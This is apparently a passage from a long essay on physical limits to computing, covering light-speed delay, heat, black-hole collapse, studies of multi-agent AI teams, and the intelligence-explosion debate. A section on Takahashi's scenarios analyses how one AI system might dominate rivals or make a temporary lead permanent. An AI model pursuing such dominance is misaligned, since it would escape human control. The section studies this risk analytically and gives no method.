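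Jordan noted that computing speed is limited again if bits have a maximum density and signals have a maximum speed, because two bits can't interact until a signal has passed between them. In the ultimate laptop, neighbouring bits would be about 3.6 × 10⁻¹² metres apart, and light would cross that distance in 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. If each bit performed one operation in that time, the laptop would perform 2 × 10⁵¹ operations per second, only about three times Lloyd's figure. For a machine with that much memory, signal delay between neighbouring bits therefore sets nearly the same limit as energy does.

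### How far away today's hardware is

Reilly and Lloyd estimate that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹ operations per second. This is too low for 2026, because the Colossus 2 data centre alone can perform about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at the low precision used for AI. The ultimate laptop's limit is 29 orders of magnitude higher than Colossus 2's speed, or 25 if each FLOP counts as 10,000 elementary operations.

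A modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. With that much energy, the Margolus–Levitin theorem would allow a flip every 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. A tick of a 4-gigahertz clock is 150 million times as long. Ordinary computers also use vast numbers of electrons for each bit for reliability. Nearly all their energy stays in the mass of their atoms.

In 2000 Lloyd calculated that if computers kept improving at the rate of Moore's law, they would take 250 years to reach the ultimate laptop. He thought it highly unlikely that they would.

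### How heavy a computer can be

With more mass M, a computer has more energy and so a higher limit on its operations, until it fits within its Schwarzschild radius, R = 2GM/c², and becomes a black hole. A ball of density ρ has a mass of (4/3)πR³ρ, and substituting this gives

R = √(3c² / 8πGρ)

For the density of water, R is 4.0 × 10¹¹ metres, farther than Mars is from the Sun. The ball would have the mass of about 136 million Suns, and light would need about 22 minutes to travel the length of its radius across empty space. (A ball of constant density in fact collapses slightly earlier, at 3.8 × 10¹¹ metres.)

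Ordinary matter could never get that far because its own weight would crush it. Even a solid diamond computer gives way at less than 10,000 kilometres. Neutron stars, which are far denser than atoms, can support only two or three times the mass of the Sun.

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Dan Roberts uses the same calculation to argue that no AI can have unlimited computing power. A server full of AI chips is slightly less dense than water, and about 10³⁷ chips at that density would form a black hole. Any cycle of machines designing better machines must therefore end. The argument establishes a ceiling, but an extremely high one, since the whole mass of the Earth would make only about 4 × 10²³ chips. Roberts accepts that the limit matters mainly to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god.

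A builder could avoid collapse by spreading the mass more thinly. Hsu's *Physical limits on information processing* calculates how much computing this would allow. The greatest mass that fits inside a given radius without collapsing is proportional to that radius, and the number of operations per second is at most proportional to the mass. The maximum computing rate is therefore proportional to the radius, at about 4 × 10⁷⁷ operations per second for each metre. Doubling the width of a machine at this limit multiplies its volume by eight but only doubles its computing rate.

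Gravity also tightens the limit on how much work can go into a single answer. Signal delay alone would let the work done in a time T grow as T⁴, and heat limits it to T³. Since the useful region's radius is at most cT/2, Hsu's limit allows only T², so four times as much work takes at least twice as long. Hsu's limit is so high that any realistic machine would reach the heat limit first.

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd later applied similar reasoning to the whole universe and concluded that it can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits so far.

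### When slow clocks matter

Gravity also slows a computer as seen from far away. The table gives the effect on a clock at the surface of four bodies.

| Body | Radius | Slowing | Time lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6,400 km | 0.7 parts per billion | 0.02 seconds |
| Sun | 696,000 km | 2 parts per million | 67 seconds |
| White dwarf with the Sun's mass | 6,400 km | 0.02% | 2 hours |
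| Neutron star with 1.4 times the Sun's mass | 12 km | 19% | 70 days |

Even on the neutron star, signal delay would usually matter more than gravitational time dilation. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel 24 kilometres, which is 80,000 cycles of a one-gigahertz processor. Time dilation would make a computation take only about a quarter longer.

### Using relativity to speed up a computation

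Slow clocks can also help a user who waits deep in a gravitational field while the computer runs far outside it. Acceleration has a similar effect. A traveller who flies away at high speed and returns is younger than a twin who stayed at home, so a computer left with the twin would have had extra time to work.

In some solutions of Einstein's equations, the gain is infinite. In a *Malament–Hogarth spacetime*, a computer can run forever by its own clock, and within a finite time a user can receive a signal sent at any point in that run. The user could then solve problems that no ordinary computer can, such as deciding whether any given program ever stops. The computer would run the program and send a signal if it stopped. If no signal had arrived by the end of the wait, the user would know that the program runs forever.

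Two familiar solutions with this property are anti-de Sitter space, which is a universe with a negative cosmological constant, and an ideal rotating black hole that lasts forever. In the black hole case, the user falls in while the computer stays outside, and on reaching an inner boundary the user could receive signals from the computer's entire future.

In April 2026 Borsten and Kim showed how quantum effects interfere with these schemes. They define α as the computer's running time divided by the user's waiting time, each measured on its own clock. For a user who accelerates through ordinary flat space, they find

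ln α ≤ πTτ

where ln is the natural logarithm, τ is the user's waiting time and T is the highest temperature the user can survive. The formula uses units in which several constants of nature equal 1. With seconds and kelvins, it becomes

ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.

The Unruh effect is a prediction of quantum theory that an accelerating observer finds empty space warm. The temperature is proportional to the acceleration, so a user who can't survive temperatures above T also has a maximum acceleration.

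A user who can tolerate 300 kelvins, about room temperature, could accelerate at 7 × 10²² metres per second squared before the Unruh effect became a problem, although no known material could survive that acceleration. At that rate, the right-hand side of the formula grows by 1.2 × 10¹⁴ every second, so after a picosecond the bound allows a speed-up of more than 10⁵³.

At an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, the Unruh temperature is only 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kelvins. Borsten and Kim's full formula gives a speed-up of less than 5 per cent for a one-year journey and about 17-fold for a ten-year one. By the end of the longer journey, the user's kinetic energy would be about 15,000 times the energy in the user's mass, so fuel would be a problem long before the quantum limit was.

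### The other ways round the limit

Other methods give smaller gains or run into similar limits. A user who circles the computer gets a constant speed-up, while the speed-up from a straight-line journey keeps growing. In a universe with a positive cosmological constant, as ours appears to have, the speed-up eventually levels off, at about 10³² for a user who can tolerate 300 kelvins.

In anti-de Sitter space, the computer has to run forever at a temperature above absolute zero. However tough it was, it would eventually collide with a particle energetic enough to destroy it. Its expected lifetime is therefore finite, and Borsten and Kim found that this limits the speed-up in much the same way as the Unruh effect.

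Real black holes evaporate, so an everlasting one would need a constant supply of radiation, which would eventually destroy the computer outside. The computer could still run for a very long time, and a fast-moving user could fall between the black hole's outer and inner boundaries in an arbitrarily short time, so a single fall can violate the bound. Borsten and Kim argue that the user would burn up at the inner boundary and couldn't fall in again, so the bound would still hold as a long-run average. This part of the argument is weaker than the calculation for flat space because it depends on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity.

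They assume throughout that the user and the computer are sizeable physical objects. They exclude a user made purely of information, whom a machine could scan, send as a light signal and rebuild at the other end. Such a user would experience no time during the trip. They also exclude users who travel by quantum teleportation.

These exclusions cover a mind that runs as software, but it would have little need of relativity to shorten its wait. Its operator could pause it until the computer had finished, and the wait would seem to it to take no time. Like the journeys and the black holes, pausing slows down the user without speeding up the computer, so anyone who stays beside the machine waits just as long for the answer.

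## Many AI agents in place of one larger mind

If delay stops one mind from growing, developers could run many minds in parallel. Companies already do this with AI agents. An agent is a language model that chooses an action, such as running a program or searching the web, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Several agents can share a job by sending one another text.

### Why agents can work far apart

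Agents tolerate delay because they exchange little data and do so rarely. Chips that share a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers exchange results 160 times per token, and each exchange carries about 8,000 numbers. That adds up to 2.6 megabytes for a token that is only about four letters of text.

At 160 exchanges between chips per token, writing a 500-token note to another agent takes 80,000 exchanges, but sending it takes one message. At 60 tokens per second, the writing takes about eight seconds, and light in glass fibre could carry the note halfway round the Earth in a tenth of a second. If the chips were that far apart, the 80,000 exchanges would take more than two hours.

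If two agents are more than twice as far apart as the Earth and the Moon, signals between them can take six seconds to go there and back. An agent that asks the other a question every ten minutes would then lose 1 per cent of its time waiting for the signals.

Messages between agents have drawbacks that don't depend on distance. Agents use tokens to write and read them, and a short message leaves out most of what its sender has worked out.

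### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work separately and the software joins their outputs. Centralised teams have a coordinating agent that assigns and checks the work. In decentralised teams, the members debate among themselves. Hybrid teams have a coordinator but let members message each other directly. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget.

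| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The last two columns give the change relative to one agent. Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3 per cent worse.

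Financial analysis divides well among agents. One can study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks are mostly sequential. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, laid out six blocks and crafted it. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked supplies that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. Their extra messages took up tokens that the single agent used for the task.

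Larger teams also communicate more. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their results that gives 157 rounds of reasoning for a team of ten, compared with about seven for a single agent. The figure for ten is an extrapolation, because they tested at most nine agents. They concluded that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. This limit applies only if the budget doesn't grow with the team.

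The 70 per cent loss in Minecraft is a poor guide to how well separate attempts can perform, because it came from the independent teams, whose software neither compared the agents' outputs nor took a vote.

The study's most robust finding is that teams of agents tend to stop improving results once a single agent working alone succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. Better models should therefore gain less from teamwork on any given task, though they can also take on harder tasks.

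### Conversation or extra attempts

A team of agents makes many calls to a model, so it may do better than one agent just because it gets more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked for this by auditing nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared when the single model answered several times and its most common answer was used.

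In one of the audited studies, five agents did better by voting without debate than by debating. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and the five agents reached 71.5 per cent after debating. A vote on the answers they gave before debating reached 74.7 per cent with less computation, so debate's gain over a single answer is not evidence that discussion helped.

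Other results are more favorable to teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that, with comparable amounts of computing, debate beat voting by 1.3 per cent, and having models combine one another's proposals beat voting by 2.7 per cent. On ordinary test questions, then, conversation has a small effect, which may be positive or negative.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a theoretical reason for expecting little gain from teams of agents. If every agent starts with the same information, their messages can't add any, although discussing it may still help them use it. Teams can gain more when each agent holds different evidence, or when there is too much for one agent to read carefully. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a test in which investors' transactions were scattered through long price tables. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it attempted the whole problem several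 times and took a vote. With separate agents for each investor, it scored 96.5 and cost only 16 per cent more. Human experts had designed this division of labour.

### Teams of a hundred or a thousand

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups of agents on 12 difficult tasks, including speeding up programs for AI chips and writing a computer-checkable proof. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and each worked for 12 hours.

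The best way to use 100 agents was generally to split them into ten separate teams of ten, whose members shared a forum and had no manager. Over the 12 tasks, the best of these teams scored on average 27 per cent higher than the best of 100 agents working alone. Wang and colleagues also tried one team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten small teams beat it on all four, by 8 to 30 per cent. The team of 100 also did worse than a team of 64 on each of these four tasks.

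They explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts will on average score

μ + σ × a

where a is about 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. On one task, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Raising the number of lone agents from 100 to 1,000 would add only about nine points. A single large team gets no benefit from luck, because it makes only one attempt. The formula correctly predicted whether small teams would beat lone agents on 9 of the 12 tasks.

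With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams helped little on tasks that were easy for the model but still helped clearly on hard ones. This fits the pattern that Kim and colleagues found.

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) used up to 1,024 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model. The agents had six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access. With no coordinator, each agent chose its own piece of work, announced it to the others and merged the result into a shared code repository.

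| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

Zhan and colleagues tried 1,024 agents on only one program, Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. The scores kept rising far beyond three or four agents, but so did the computing budget. A group of 128 agents could use up to 128 times as much computation as one agent and scored about one and a half times as high on average.

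Extra agents also saved time. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests when Zhan and colleagues checked after half an hour. It took 32 agents an hour to reach 30 per cent and 8 agents an hour and a half, while a single agent had not reached it after two hours.

### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 of its Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that they searched more than 200,000 enzymes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the agents picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for one of the enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement's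 function is unknown, but it resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

If all 950 agents worked the whole time, a single agent would have needed 2.3 years to do the same amount of work. Almost all the work in a search like this can be done in parallel.

How much the agents did by themselves is disputed. Anthropic said that its scientists gave only high-level direction. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the scientists supplied five example enzymes and did not describe their exact prompts. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, came across the same enzymes in 2022 and had shared unpublished drafts about them with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see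 those conversations. Mestre can't show that his work reached the model, and he thinks a more likely explanation is that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

If the scientists decided where to look, the agents mainly added throughput, while people did the part of research that is harder to divide. Anthropic has not reported a similar search with fewer agents, so we can't tell how much the last few hundred contributed.

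### Ten times as many researchers

Economists have studied the same question for human researchers. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the rate of discovery is proportional to

L^λ

where L is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) shows how well their efforts add up. (The full formula also includes existing knowledge, which we hold fixed here.) If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If λ is lower, researchers are "stepping on toes", for example by working on the same idea without knowing it.

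In 1993 Samuel Kortum reported that, in published estimates, a 1% increase in research spending raised the number of patents by 0.1% to 0.6%. Patents are a crude measure of discovery, and economists often use higher values, up to 1%, in models of growth.

| λ | Discoveries from ten times as many researchers | Researchers needed for ten times the discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times as many | 10 billion times as many |
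| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 320 times |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 46 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who make 12 discoveries a year. With λ between 0.1 and 0.6, 1,000 researchers would make between 15 and 48. If the original 100 could think and run their experiments ten times faster, they would make 120, whatever the value of λ, because they would do ten years' work in one. Speeding up researchers therefore yields more discoveries than increasing their number by the same factor, unless λ is 1. However, experiments on living cells are hard to speed up.

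The pandoc test gives a rough value of λ for AI agents. A group of 128 agents reached the same score as a group of 8 in a third of the time, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. This estimate comes from one program, checked every half hour, and may not apply to research.

### Copies of one model

Copies of a model may duplicate each other's work more than people do. Scientists have had different teachers, read different books and made different mistakes. Copies have had the same training, so they tend to try the same approach first and go wrong in the same way.

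*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 models, with teams of up to 30 agents. When the agents had to estimate unfamiliar quantities, about 87 per cent of their squared error came from biases that all copies of a model shared. Averaging can cancel only the other 13 per cent. Since the square root of 0.87 is 0.93, averaging even an unlimited number of copies would reduce the typical error by only 7 per cent. Conversation can make matters worse, because agents often settle on a false consensus when they interact (*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026).

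Using several different models improved the estimates in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, but on problems where one correct answer is enough, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member. Kim and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models under a coordinator did worse than using only the strong one.

In other ways, copies should be easier to organise than people. An operator can duplicate an agent with everything it has read so far, whereas a new employee needs months to catch up. The thousandth copy is also as able as the first, while a field that hires ten times as many people may have to accept less talented ones.

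Developers can also train copies to work together. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model whose developers rewarded all the agents in a team for their joint result. When it could recruit eight helpers, the model scored higher on 12 of 16 tests, and its average across all 16 rose by 3.6 points. On rebuilding programs, it scored about 31 per cent with or without helpers, while Nemotron 3 Super, built on the same base model without this training, fell from 13 per cent alone to 4 per cent as a team. The team-trained model still did worse with helpers on command-line work.

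### Takahashi's ecosystem

Physical limits might also lead to a world with many machine intelligences even if nobody planned it. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes four possible outcomes:

- **Singleton:** one superintelligence gains an advantage that no rival can overcome.
- **Multipolar:** treaties or rivalry prevent this, though it remains possible.
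- **Ecosystem:** limits on performance keep any one system from dominating, and many depend on one another.
- **Upper bound:** machines never learn to act without human instructions.

Takahashi's argument from location starts from the claim that to dominate its rivals, an agent has to predict what they will do and act before they can respond. The whole agent can't respond faster than signals can travel between its main computing parts, so distant hardware doesn't help in a fast contest. Extra computing power also brings only a small advantage, because many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they grow.

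An agent could place copies of itself around the world to react locally. But if the copies have to agree before acting, they must wait for one another's messages. Theorems in distributed computing show that no system can guarantee quick agreement when machines or connections may fail. Takahashi concludes that copies don't give an unlimited advantage either, and considers the speed of light a much stricter limit than the energy that computing requires.

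How much this matters depends on the pace of the contest. A signal takes a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, which is slow for automated share trading but very fast compared with building a factory or winning an election. On Earth, location alone seems unlikely to prevent one system from dominating slower human affairs. The argument is much stronger between Earth and Mars, where messages take 3 to 22 minutes each way.

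Copies with the same goals might also act consistently without consulting each other, so rivals could face something like a single opponent in many locations. Takahashi also accepts that an agent with a lucky, temporary lead could make that lead permanent before others catch up.

### What a group can replace

A group of less capable agents can match a more capable one when a program can check the results. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat a team of ten Qwen agents at formalising a proof. But five Sol agents cost as much as eight Qwen teams, and the best of the eight teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best of the five Sol agents. At equal cost, the Qwen teams won on four of the eight tasks compared.

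Without a reliable check, a group of agents may produce the right answer and fail to recognise it. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that larger teams were 5 to 20 percentage points more likely to include an agent with the correct answer, but choosing the most common answer captured almost none of this gain.

Adding agents sometimes helps more than giving one agent more time. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, doubling an agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for 6 hours gained 5.4 points. Long sessions may stall partly because agents hold on to old ideas. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), a team of agents that periodically discarded its history finished one task 15 per cent ahead of agents working in parallel.

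Adding more agents can't replace faster thinking when each step of the work depends on the one before, as Amdahl's law implies. If a thousand agents look for the next step of a proof, one of them may find it sooner than a single agent would. But the group still has to take the steps in order, and a faster mind would finish each step sooner.

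## What finite ceilings do to the intelligence-explosion argument

Good's explosion requires each machine to design a better one. If a better machine needs more computation, and therefore more hardware, each machine has to be larger than the last. But each increase in size helps less, because signals take longer to cross a larger machine, its heat is harder to remove, and latency eventually limits the size of training runs. At some point the next machine would be no better than the one that designed it, and greater intelligence wouldn't help because no designer can raise the speed of light.

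This is a good objection if machines can improve only by growing larger. Anyone who makes it must also specify where improvement stops, because a rise that ends far above the human level is still the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described.

### Limits of unknown height

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh expects machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that their intelligence will then grow exponentially. He argues partly that physics limits any thinking machine, and that complex systems often have further limits of their own. His example is Dunbar's number. Among primates, brain size correlates with the size of social groups, and the pattern suggests that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit.

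Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, answered Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He accepts that limits exist but thinks they may be so far away that progress would still look like an explosion. He also suggests that physical constants might change over time, but this adds little support to his argument. Neither of them estimates how high the ceiling is, so their exchange doesn't settle whether progress would look like an explosion before reaching it.

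To illustrate diminishing returns, Walsh imagines a machine whose every improvement is half as large as the one before. If it starts at level 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, it never reaches level 2. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That is true, but this series grows extremely slowly. A machine that improved this way would need 12,366 improvements to reach ten times its starting level, which would take 34 years at one a day. It would need about 10⁴³ improvements to reach a hundred times its starting level. In practice, a machine with no ceiling can therefore be as limited as a machine with one.

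Walsh's favourite objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. His example in 2016 was that neural networks had learned to recognise speech without improving the methods that trained them. Yampolskiy calls this probably the strongest of the objections, but answers that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. Walsh's example is dated now that AI researchers use AI in their own work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much faster the researchers make discoveries.

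### A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion

One version of the explosion argument concerns speed alone. Suppose engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and AI systems of human ability take over the work. They finish the first doubling in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

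In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) accepts that physics will probably prevent this infinity. But the ceiling makes little difference to the scenario. Ten doublings give a thousandfold speed-up, and the machines would complete the tenth about a day and a half before the end of the four years. If speed stopped rising there, almost all of the four years would be unchanged. The scenario fails much earlier if each doubling takes more work than the last.

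Hutter mainly argues that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of minds in a simulated world. If the operators speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world has slowed down. If the operators speed up only the minds, the inhabitants can think longer about each thing they observe, but they get less new information per thought. If the operators use the extra hardware to add inhabitants, nobody becomes more intelligent, although the society may invent things faster.

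Intelligence may also have a maximum in principle. Hutter treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, scored on a mathematical scale from zero to one. An ideal agent called AIXI has the top score, but no real computer can run it. Hutter doubts that people are already near the top, but he can't rule it out.

He also separates an *inward* explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an *outward* one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of the same quality. The objection from size applies mainly to outward growth, because an inward explosion doesn't require a bigger machine. Delay still matters there, because the parts stay as far apart as they were and faster parts do more steps while they wait for signals.

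### A thousand times human level

Loosemore and his co-author Ben Goertzel defended the intelligence-explosion argument in reply to Sandberg, who had asked a mailing list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. Sandberg's seven candidates included bandwidth and "lightspeed lags".

Their claim is modest by the standards of the subject. They call human-level intelligence 1H and argue only for a rise to 100H or 1,000H, which they would count as an explosion even if it took a century. They think nobody can yet reason sensibly about million-fold or trillion-fold increases. But 1,000H would be dramatic enough. If the 1,000-fold increase were entirely in speed, an AI scientist could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

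Loosemore and Goertzel argue that light-speed delay is unlikely to prevent a large speed-up over the brain, because neurons are so slow. Brains send signals through fluid-filled tubes with slow molecular gates because silicon and copper were not available to evolution. They consider a thousandfold speed-up from changing the materials a conservative estimate. Delay could prevent it only if the brain's design happened to be near two limits at once, one set by its chemistry and the other by the speed of light in any other material. Natural selection never acted on silicon brains, so it could not have brought the two limits together, and they find such a coincidence quite implausible.

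They treat bandwidth in much the same way. Many AI systems could divide up the research, so the systems would rarely have to wait for a free channel. Bandwidth could be a problem inside a single system. If working memory needs every part to connect to every other, it may be very hard to enlarge, which could limit what they call depth of thought. But they expect speed to rise by several orders of magnitude before that happens. They respond similarly to the difficulty of improving complex software, since an AI that couldn't improve its own software could still move to faster hardware.

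### Testing the claim

Arithmetic can replace the coincidence argument. Ringo and colleagues estimated that a typical signal takes about 25 milliseconds to travel between the sides of the human brain. A machine of the same design running a thousand times faster would have 25 microseconds for the crossing, and light in glass fibre travels five kilometres in that time. The table shows how wide a machine could be at various speeds while keeping the same proportion of delay as the brain.

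| Speed compared with a person | Greatest width | Volume in human brains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 km | 5 × 10²² |
| 1,000 | 5 km | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 1 million | 5 m | 50,000 |
| 37 million | 14 cm | 1 |

Loosemore and Goertzel are right about light by a wide margin, but the margin for real electronics is smaller. The fastest exchanges that Shen and colleagues measured among 64 chips took 2.4 microseconds, about a ten-thousandth of the brain's 25 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a thousandfold speed-up, but not for a millionfold one.

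The table also helps answer whether a faster brain-like machine could be a smarter one. Because neurons are slow, a builder has room to make such a machine faster or larger. Every tenfold gain in speed cuts the maximum volume a thousandfold. At 1,000 times human speed, the maximum is still so large that speed hardly restricts size, but at a million times it does. Whether the extra volume would add intelligence is a separate question, and the evidence from animal brains is mixed.

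Walsh uses an example from the writer Vernor Vinge to show the weakness of speed alone. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried the experiment, and that an old Intel 286 processor could recognise live speech if it ran fast enough. The two examples conflict less than they seem to, because the processor only needs to run a known program in time, while the dog may have no equivalent of a chess program. Loosemore and Goertzel start from an AI that can already do AI research as well as a person. It resembles the processor more than the dog, so running it faster would produce more research per year.

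Experiments threaten Loosemore and Goertzel's figure more than the speed of light does. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a week-long experiment takes 19 years. Loosemore and Goertzel again argue from coincidence. Laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow, and it would be odd if research had reached both limits at once. That is a fair description of research now, but faster thinking removes only the shortage of scientists. If a tenth of a project's time goes on experiments that can't be sped up, then by Amdahl's law a thousandfold gain in thinking speed finishes the project only about ten times sooner. Loosemore and Goertzel expect cleverer scientists to devise quicker experiments. This would surely happen in some fields, but the pair admit that nobody knows how far it could go.

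### The room left before physical limits

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate the ceiling in *effective compute*. This is computation adjusted for better software, so doubling a program's efficiency counts as doubling the hardware. They set aside human obstacles such as regulation and ask how much each of three sources could add.

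For software, they compare AI with people, putting a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP and assuming that GPT-6 will take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each operation is equally useful in both, GPT-6 learns 5 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. People aren't ideal learners either, since they spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build their brains from living tissue. Davidson estimated that better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. The total is then 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

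The estimate for chip technology starts from Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. A calculation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, and the estimate uses 10, so the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips reach about 10¹³, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, counted as 6 in the totals. The present kind of chip can achieve only about 2 of these.

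Energy is the limit on chip production. AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and this share could perhaps grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, or roughly 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another 9 orders of magnitude, for a total of 14.

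Adding the orders of magnitude gives a total for each kind of explosion.

| Kind of explosion | Software | Chip technology | Chip production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 13 | | | 13 |
| Software and chip technology | 13 | 6 | | 19 |
| All three, on Earth | 13 | 6 | 5 | 24 |
| All three, with all the Sun's energy | 13 | 6 | 14 | 33 |

Davidson and colleagues call this a rough research note, and several inputs are shaky. The software figure is the largest part of the total for Earth and also the weakest. Using the ends of its range instead of the midpoint would change the total from 24 to 20 or 28. Its starting point also now looks wrong. OpenAI released a GPT-6 model in 2026 that is very unlikely to have used 10²⁹ FLOP, because even Colossus 2 would need about seven years to do that much computation. If we start instead from what Colossus 2 could do in three months, the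 software figure drops from 13 to about 11.5.

The chip figure depends on how many bits a calculation has to erase. It assumes ten, which is close to the minimum. If a real circuit erased 10,000, the number of elementary operations we allowed per FLOP when comparing Colossus 2 with Lloyd's laptop, the remaining room for improvement would shrink from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 3.5. Reversible circuits could recover some of that room.

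The energy figure for Earth is ambitious, because three thousand times the world's present energy use is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

Davidson and colleagues don't include signal delay in their calculation. They count joules and operations per joule, so their totals measure throughput, however far apart the chips are. The omission hardly matters for most of the estimate, because 19 of the 24 orders of magnitude available on Earth come from better software and chips, which don't need a larger machine. In Hutter's terms, this is inward growth. Delay would matter more only if engineers used the better chips to run each step faster instead of running more steps in parallel.

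The other 5 require more hardware, but they don't make a machine very wide. Colossus 2 uses about a gigawatt, so a site 100,000 times as large would use about 100 terawatts. At 100 kilowatts per cubic metre, its racks would fill a cube a kilometre wide, but the cube would produce about 17 times as much heat as its surface could shed at 100 watts per square centimetre. If the racks were instead spread out in a layer ten metres thick, they would cover a square ten kilometres wide. Light in fibre would cross it in about 50 microseconds, roughly five times as long as one exchange within a server took in 2024. Supplying 100 terawatts to a single site might be harder than tolerating that delay.

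Delay matters for the last 9 orders of magnitude. Hardware that used all the Sun's energy would surround the Sun, and at the Earth's distance its parts would be 11 light-minutes apart on average. The total of 33 orders of magnitude therefore describes what a vast population of machines could do together. A single mind that needed frequent exchanges among its parts could use only a tiny fraction of that total.

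### What an order of magnitude buys

If capability rises slowly with computation, even thirteen more orders of magnitude might add little. Recent AI models give some idea of the rate. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year, while non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year.

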